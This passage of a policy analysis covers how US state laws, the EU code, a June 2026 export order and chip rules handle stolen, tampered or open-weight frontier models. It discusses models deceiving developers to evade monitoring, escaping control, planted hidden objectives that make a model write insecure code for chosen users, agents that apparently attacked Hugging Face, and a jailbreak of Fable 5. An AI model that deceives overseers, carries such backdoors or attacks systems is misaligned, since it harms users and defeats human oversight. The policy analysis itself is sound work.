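| Models covered | Over 10^25 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
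| Duty on theft and tampering | Adequate cybersecurity | Publish and follow a framework that covers both | The same, "in detail" | The same, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
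| Outside check | The Commission can demand information and access to the model | None required | None required | Annual audit from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under the state laws, the framework duty and the fines of up to $1 million or $3 million apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report incidents, but none of the three laws sets a fine for failing to do so.

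### Reporting depends on injury

Under all three state laws, a developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury". A developer therefore has no duty under this heading to report that its model was stolen or secretly altered until someone is injured or killed as a result.

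SB 53 contains a second, slightly wider definition, under which property damage is also enough. But that definition is in the whistleblower section, where it helps decide which employees the law protects. It does not extend the company's duty to report.

The second kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means an incident that contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". The oversight condition fits accidents better than deliberate attacks. If people directed a stolen model as closely as the GTG-1002 group directed Claude, and it caused more than $1 billion in damage, a court might decide that their oversight was meaningful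 and that the harm did not count.

The third kind is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if no harm results. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

Even a serious event may not meet these conditions. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are not known to have injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage, so whether California law required a report probably depends on whether the models deceived OpenAI in the sense of the fourth category.

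A shorter deadline of 24 hours applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But an altered model that is about to kill someone and has not deceived its developer may not qualify as a critical safety incident, so the wording does not clearly require the developer to warn anyone. Most companies would call the police anyway, though a company whose own leaders had altered the model might not.

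### An employee plants a hidden objective

Suppose an engineer at a company covered by all four laws has permission to edit its post-training data. In January 2028 the engineer adds examples that teach a new model to write subtly insecure code for one government's agencies. The company releases the model in February. On 1 June a colleague finds the examples, and tests confirm that the model learned the behavior. As far as anyone can tell, nobody has exploited the insecure code.

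The engineer may have committed a crime, though the gaps in hacking and trade secret law would make a prosecution uncertain. The company's duties are separate.

The company's framework should already have described how it protects weights from unauthorised modification by insiders. If the company promised there that two people would approve every change to the training data, but the engineer worked alone, it has broken its own rule and a state attorney general could seek a fine. If the framework covered only direct access to the weights, the company may have complied. It could also argue that the engineer was authorised to edit the data, so the change was not "unauthorized".

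The company probably does not have to report the discovery to any of the three states. Nobody has died or been injured, which rules out most categories. Only deception remains, and the state would have to show that the model deceived the company itself and that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Insecure code in a power grid might meet that test, but on a tourism website it would not.

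How the company finds the problem could also matter. The exclusion for evaluations may apply if auditors provoke the behaviour in a test designed for that purpose, but may not if the behaviour appears in ordinary use. A company that looks carefully for hidden objectives could therefore have less to report than one that finds them by chance. The first company would still have to report if its records showed the same deception outside the tests, so a regulator could ask for those records too.

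Under the EU's code, an authority would be more likely to find out. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. An employee's misuse of permitted access may not count as such a breach. But signatories also give the AI Office a report on each model explaining why its risks are acceptable, and they must update the report when they have reason to think that explanation no longer holds. Discovering a planted objective would probably give them such a reason.

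| What the company discovers | California | New York and Illinois | EU, if the company signed the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planted objective that has harmed nobody | Probably no report | Probably no report | Probably an updated model report |
| The same, but the model deceived the company in ordinary use and could help cause a catastrophe | 15 days | 72 hours | Probably an updated model report |
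| Stolen weights that have harmed nobody | No report | No report | 5 days |
| An unauthorised change to the weights that killed someone | 15 days | 72 hours | 10 days |

A state might still hear about the engineer another way. Large developers must send each state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. If the company used the corrupted model for its own research and assessed that risk, the next summary might mention the problem. The state would keep the summary confidential.

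The Illinois auditor might also notice that somebody skipped an approval. If the company received the audit report on 1 November, it would have to publish a redacted copy by 1 December, six months after the discovery. The auditor checks whether the company followed the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, but doesn't have to test the model, and so could miss an objective that two people had approved.

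The colleague could go to the authorities, but the law might not protect them. California and Illinois forbid a company to punish staff responsible for managing critical risks for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Illinois also protects any other employee who reports a violation in good faith. But if the company has no duty to report the tampering, its silence is not a violation. The colleague would then have to show that the danger was great enough, or rely on more general whistleblower laws. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

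None of the three state laws, in California, New York and Illinois, requires the company to tell the government whose code was corrupted, so the affected customers might be the last to find out.

If the chief executive ordered the engineer to plant the objective, the change may not be "unauthorized", so the framework duty and the first reporting category might not apply. Two other rules help in this case. Large developers in California and Illinois must let covered staff report dangers anonymously inside the company. They must share these reports with their officers and directors every quarter, but must not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. And if the company publicly claimed that its models served only their users, and the objective created a catastrophic risk, the claim could be an illegal false statement about how the company manages such risk.

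### Enforcement by December 2026

Regulators have had little time to enforce these laws. New York and Illinois cannot yet enforce theirs. Developers' duties under the EU's law began in August 2025, but the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could not demand information, obtain access to models or order recalls until 2 August 2026.

Requests for information may be the most useful of these powers against hidden tampering. The Commission doesn't have to wait for an incident to ask how a company stores its weights and who may change its training data. It relies on the company to answer honestly, though it can compare the answers with the company's earlier reports and fine it for giving incorrect information.

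In California, developers and members of the public can send confidential reports through an online portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and will contain only anonymised totals. Even a total of zero would be weak evidence against tampering, because companies don't have to report tampering that has hurt nobody.

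New York may be able to close this gap without a new statute. The RAISE Act allows the new office to consider additional reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The office could require companies to report any deliberate alteration of a frontier model, even if it caused no harm. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the state's Attorney General will share enforcement with the office.

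### Federal law in the United States

The US has no comprehensive federal AI law. The closest thing to a federal security policy is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an interview with lawyers at the firm Cravath, the order sets a policy of working with companies to protect American intellectual property from theft. It also directs the Treasury to create a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

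The order also directs agencies to develop a classified test for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, the government could examine these models for 30 days before their wider release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but the administration shortened the period after industry raised concerns. The order does not make this review a condition of release.

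The order directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. In Becker's terms, this could raise the probability of punishment without changing the penalty. It would not help against an undetected saboteur.

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" AI development. The companies promise internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor could help expose a secret loyalty that a company's leaders planted in a model, but the accord is not legally enforceable, so those leaders could refuse to cooperate.

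Congress may do more in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The new version would expand safety incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Those audits could help catch a hidden objective before one model passes it to the next.

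Federal law could also weaken the states' laws. According to the same report, the rewritten bill would override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one. A bill that overrode all of them could replace Illinois's audit with something weaker. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January must start again.

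Proposals from outside Congress go further. According to Lau and colleagues, a plan by the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, would require incident reporting and let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. On 18 November California published recommendations for new AI legislation. Varona (2026) reports that they include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. Binding security standards would go beyond SB 53, which lets each company choose its own.

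### Arguments for regulating the developer

A state can fine a developer more easily than it can punish someone who might steal the developer's model, because the developer has an address, assets and employees who can testify. The Philippine authorities could not prosecute Onel de Guzman, and the US probably cannot reach the operators behind GTG-1002. New York and Illinois make enforcement against large developers easier by requiring them to name three contacts and disclose their main owners.

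The duties also apply before any harm occurs. Under Shavell's analysis, this makes sense for a company that could never pay for the damage a very dangerous model might do. The analysis also gives a reason to let companies write their own frameworks, because they know more about their systems than a regulator does.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker warned when he signed SB 315 against letting a few companies "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", the Daily Herald reported. The theft of a dangerous model could harm the public in this way.

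### Arguments against, and some replies

A company can satisfy the state laws with good paperwork and mediocre security. The laws may also discourage firm promises, because a careful lawyer would recommend vaguer ones, which are harder to prove broken. Suppose one company promises that two people will approve every change to its training data, while another promises only "appropriate controls". If each lets one unapproved change through, the first has clearly broken its framework, but the second can argue that its controls were appropriate.

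New York's requirement for detail and Illinois's requirement that an auditor assess the company's internal controls both make vague promises riskier. But auditors can only measure a company against the law and the company's own framework. A legislature could solve this problem more directly by setting a minimum standard. For example, it could require companies to protect their models against the attackers described in RAND's SL3 and let them choose the methods.

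A fixed standard could become outdated, and companies might stop improving once they reached it. The four laws are vague enough to partly avoid this. The states require companies to review their frameworks every year and to explain how they incorporate national and international standards. If a standards body adopted something like the SL5 draft, companies would have to address it in their frameworks, though they could explain why they chose not to follow it.

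The fines may also be too small. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent would cost that company $600 million, or 11 days' revenue. A state can fine a company separately for each violation, and bad publicity may hurt more than the fine. But a company that expects to keep a theft secret would expect neither the fine nor the publicity.

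Small developers largely escape the state laws. Someone who retrains a published model would normally use far less computing power than the threshold, and even a company that reaches it avoids most of the duties if its revenue is under $500 million. If training becomes more efficient, developers will also be able to build equally capable models while staying below the threshold. For example, if the computing power needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in just over two years.

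California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be necessary. From 2027, a state agency must recommend every year whether to change the law's definitions. For now, concentrating on the largest developers makes some sense, because a thief or saboteur has the most to gain from the most capable models, and a start-up could not easily afford a security team of 100 people.

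The laws cover foreign developers but are harder to enforce against them. A state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or assets in the US. The EU has a stronger position because it can restrict a model's sale in a market that most large developers want, but that does not work against a company that publishes its weights for free and doesn't care about European customers. A company would also be unlikely to report a secret loyalty that a foreign government had ordered it to plant.

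The injury condition is easier to fix, but removing it entirely would cause problems. "Unauthorized access" could then include an employee opening the wrong folder, and regulators would receive many trivial reports. Companies might also search less carefully for tampering if every discovery brought an investigation. A legislature could keep the condition for mere access and drop it for theft and deliberate alteration, which should be much rarer. It could also promise lower fines to companies that find tampering themselves and report it quickly.

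## Controlling release: the June 2026 export order and openly published weights

California, New York and Illinois can fine a careless developer, but a fine does not take a dangerous model offline. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department took two models offline by telling Anthropic that foreigners could not use them without an export licence. Anthropic obeyed, and was able to because it controlled the servers the models ran on. No government could do the same to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

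### The order of 12 June 2026

Claude Mythos 5 is a later version of the model that outsiders accessed through a contractor's credentials in April. Anthropic withheld it from the public because of its hacking abilities. On 9 June the company released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against use in cyber attacks. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

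Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, and would face civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the US. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

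Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. He did not say what evidence had convinced him. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the warning to a researcher at Amazon, whose chief executive passed it to officials.

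David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor software flaws, all previously known, which other public models could also find. The law firm Steptoe reports that in one case the model also showed how to exploit a flaw, which sounds somewhat more serious than Anthropic's account. More than 80 cyber security executives and experts nevertheless asked the government to lift the restrictions.

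Some observers suspected a political motive. The government had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. But officials may have had other concerns that Lutnick left out of the letter. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), they objected to Anthropic giving Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

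On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new safety filter that Commerce's own AI laboratory had tested. Later in July Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, even though Anthropic no longer needed a licence to offer it more widely.

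The order would have stopped someone in the middle of an attack with Fable 5 much faster than a prosecution could. But there is no public evidence that anyone was using the jailbreak to do harm, and the order applied only to foreigners. Americans lost access too, but only because Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality.

### Whether using a model is an export

Export law let the Commerce Department act within a day. The department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never to cover all foreigners worldwide.

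Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A regulation also lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second power is an odd basis for the order, which also stopped Canadians from using Fable 5.

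Both powers concern exports, so the order was lawful only if Anthropic exports something when a foreigner uses its model. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US counts as exporting it to that person's home country and requires the same licence. Rozenshtein considers three things that Anthropic might be exporting.

| Possible export | Whom a control would affect | Main difficulty |
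|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with them, and anyone who receives a copy | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyber attack | Foreign users who receive them | Lutnick restricted the models, not particular answers |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Commerce has long treated cloud software as a service, not an export |

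The third theory fits the order best but has the weakest legal support. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend BIS's power to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power.

Commerce could argue that access to a chatbot eventually gives away its technology, because a foreign company could distil an imitation by training a model on the chatbot's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can, with effort, work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules don't treat giving the finished program to foreigners in the US as an export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should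 not turn a chatbot into controlled technology.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week later, leaving the court little to block.

The weights themselves fit export law much better, and the Biden administration had already tried to control them. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, Commerce's only specific control on model weights, required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. In May 2025, about a year before the June 2026 order, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The formal repeal came only in November 2026.

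### From one letter to a licensing practice

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which made the government's review of new models voluntary and expressly did not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But after the Anthropic order, other developers had good reason to cooperate with the review.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model to only about 20 approved organisations. Neither OpenAI nor the government published the list, and organisations could not apply to join it. By 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. According to Lutnick, Anthropic committed to work with the government on standards and protocols for its own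 releases.

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a statute. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) makes the same complaint. The administration reportedly finished its framework for the reviews in early August but did not publish it. The framework was still secret in October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out that the public did not know which models it covered, who could see it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

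Only a rough outline of the practice is public. A developer shows the government a new model, and the government may ask the developer to release it first to a short list of trusted partners. Nobody outside the process knows what a model has to do to pass. It is also unclear what would happen to a company that refused, though the Anthropic order suggests an answer.

Commerce defended its approach by pointing out that it had resolved its concerns about Mythos 5 in two weeks. Speed matters if a model is dangerous, and a legislature would have struggled to act in two months. But secrecy makes the power easy to abuse. Conner worries that an administration could give one political party early access to a new model, or secretly demand that a developer change what its model says as a condition of release. In the second case, the government would be the malicious actor, and the company would have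 a strong incentive to hide the change.

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Conner similarly wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Other governments object that their companies depend on models that the US government can turn off. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that this power would harm both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies.

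### Weights that nobody can recall

In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers, who had to apply for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the internet forum 4chan, and people began sharing copies. Meta asked websites to take them down, but it could not delete the copies on private computers.

An export order would not have helped. Even if Meta had fully obeyed a letter like Lutnick's by closing its application page and cutting off every approved researcher, the leaked copies would still have worked.

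Retraining a model can also be cheap. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University turned the smallest LLaMA model into a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600. Their purpose was harmless, but a malicious actor could retrain a model to cause harm. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that people can also bypass the safeguards built into an open-weight model.

Meta intended to limit access to LLaMA, but many developers now publish their weights on purpose. US export rules generally exempt published software, so the law that Commerce used against a hosted model is weakest against open-weight models, which are the hardest to control. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only if governments apply them at the right points in the supply chain.

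### How much time a restriction buys

Restricting the best closed models delays a malicious actor only until an open-weight model can do the same things. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found the best Chinese open-weight models to be 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months in 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In July, CAISI judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable to an American model released about six months earlier.

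These estimates give a rough date for when an open-weight model might match Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026.

| Assumed lag | An open-weight model matches Fable 5 in about |
|---|---|
| 4 months | October 2026 |
| 6 months | December 2026 |
| 8 months | February 2027 |

The date depends heavily on the task. In July, five weeks after Fable 5 came out, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Fable 5 on a major coding leaderboard. A model can do well on one leaderboard and still be months behind at finding and exploiting software flaws, so this does not mean K3 was equally dangerous. But a government that planned on eight months might have much less.

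Distillation makes the lag harder to predict. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has said that Moonshot distilled Fable to build K3. Fable had been public for only about 18 days when K3 appeared, three before the suspension and fifteen after it. If Kratsios is right, even brief public access can help competitors catch up, and keeping a model from the public could lengthen the lag. The claim needs more evidence, particularly because Moonshot would have had to train on Fable's answers, test the result and release it in the same few weeks.

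A delay of a few months can still be useful. When Commerce partly lifted its order, it first let organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5. They could look for flaws in their own systems and repair them before criminals had an equally capable model. The delay helps most with flaws that defenders can fix quickly. It helps much less when a hospital cannot afford to replace its old computers, or when a defence might take years to develop, as with a new pathogen.

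### Making open weights harder to misuse

Teaching a model to refuse certain requests leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep that knowledge out by removing text related to biological threats from the training data before training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them further on relevant text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models withstood when developers added the protection after training. The filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities.

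The filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the conversation, for instance from a search tool, so filtering helps most when that information is hard to find elsewhere. The models were also far smaller than today's best ones, and larger models may learn from fewer examples. If so, the few dangerous documents that a filter misses could matter more.

Later work addresses those missed documents. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues trained models so that knowledge of a chosen subject would collect in certain weights, which they could then delete. They tested this by removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did with a method that suppresses knowledge after training. These models were small too, and even seven times as many steps may still take little compute.

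Attackers can also try approaches that the defenders did not test. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that two earlier defences often failed after minor changes to the tests that had seemed to show they worked. A law that required developers to publish only "tamper-resistant" models would have to specify how much retraining the models must resist, and independent testers would have to try many methods of attack.

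Filtering works better against biological threats than against hacking. A model can be useful to most people with little information about pathogens, but writing good software requires much of the knowledge that a hacker uses. Filtering also doesn't control a model's objectives. Someone could still take a model with no dangerous biological knowledge and train it to defraud people, because fraud requires little more than fluent writing.

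### Chips and rented computing power

If governments cannot recall the weights, they can try to limit the computing power that people need to retrain and run them. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China for several years, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries' data centres. An interim rule meant to close this gap took effect on 19 November 2026.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives a company based in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or another country on a US list access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to roughly the combined power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already exceed the limit for such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also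 applies when someone uses rented chips to train or supply models for those customers, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

The limit is much better at stopping someone from building a large model than from altering one. Researchers estimate the number of operations needed to train a model as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

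Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Retraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens, the most that O'Brien and colleagues tried, therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations. If an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, one chip could do this in less than nine hours. At the same rate, 750 chips would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the American state laws begin to apply.

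A large model needs more chips to retrain than a small one, partly because its weights don't fit in one chip's memory, but still far fewer than 750. The rule also doesn't cover customers who have no connection to a listed country, such as a criminal in Ohio who rents chips from an American data centre.

Data centres could do more by checking who their customers are. The rule already encourages this, because suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers are connected to a listed country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if the data centre doesn't provide this information, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before selling. But the checks concern ownership, not how customers plan to use the chips. Retraining a model to cause harm uses the same kind of computation as retraining it to answer customer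 complaints, so a data centre would have to inspect its customers' data to tell the difference.

The rule raises much the same legal question as the Anthropic order. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power is a service outside its rules, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming that it needed new powers. BIS now also maintains that renting restricted chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

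Chip controls also depend on the government's willingness to enforce them. According to Lau and colleagues, records released in November showed that Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped by then. Members of Congress want to limit this discretion. The AI OVERWATCH Act, proposed for the annual defence bill, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving Chinese customers remote access to them.

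### Whether governments should restrict publication

The main argument for restricting the publication of model weights is that it cannot be undone. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in its open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people stop using the old one, and a malicious actor has no reason to stop. A mistake that does little harm with today's models could be disastrous with an AGI.

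Restrictions in one country would also leave everyone free to use models from another. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American models 36.5 per cent. According to another commentary, published in Just Security, shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would lead more of the world to build on Chinese models. That would be bad for anyone worried about hidden objectives, because users cannot verify how those models were trained.

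The consulting firm Booz Allen reported in June 2026 that three of the four Chinese coding models it tested wrote less secure code when told that the user worked for the US government. Somebody may have planted this behaviour, or it could be an accidental result of training on text hostile to the US. The Manhattan Institute, which cites the test, says there is no public evidence of a backdoor planted by the Chinese state. Discovering and studying the behaviour would have been harder if researchers had needed the developers' permission.

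Open weights help defenders too. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It finished the work with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, running on its own servers. Independent researchers also need weights to look for backdoors inside a model. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that a mix of open and closed models encourages competition and spreads defensive tools more widely.

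Developers can test models before publishing them and still preserve these benefits. An article in Tech Policy Press calls banning open-weight models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks, just like other developers. The Manhattan Institute suggests letting leading American companies cooperate on security without breaking competition law in return for regularly publishing capable open-weight models that have passed independent risk evaluations. Requiring testing before publication would be more useful than a rule that applied afterwards, but it would bind only developers within the country's reach, and a malicious developer could ignore it and publish anonymously.

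China may eventually impose its own restrictions. Thorbecke writes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that China proposed export controls in October 2026 that could apply to its open-weight models. If both countries restricted their most capable models, a malicious actor would have to wait longer for an open-weight equivalent.

### Whether weights are speech

In the US, a law that requires permission to publish weights might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A similar question arose in the 1990s, when the government required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get an export licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that his code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on publishing it. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government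 relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

The comparison only partly favours developers. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, and Bernstein used his to explain an idea. Nobody can read a file of several hundred billion numbers that way. Developers could reply that publishing weights lets other researchers study and build on their work, which is also why scientists publish data. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled.

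Even if weights are speech, the government can sometimes restrict what they do. In 2001 another federal appeals court accepted that a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was partly speech, but upheld a ban on distributing it because the ban targeted the program's function. A government could similarly argue that it wants to restrict a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks, not any opinion the model might express. This argument would be less convincing if officials had also asked the developer to change the model's political answers.

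Vagle recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The law could set clear standards, require a decision within a fixed time, let the developer go to court, and make the government prove that publication would be dangerous. Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic a way to apply for a licence but no standard to meet. Such protections would delay the government, perhaps by weeks. That delay could be risky with a hosted model, but a judge could order the company to suspend access during the case. With open weights, the government would have to act before publication, because it could not recall them afterwards even if it won the case.
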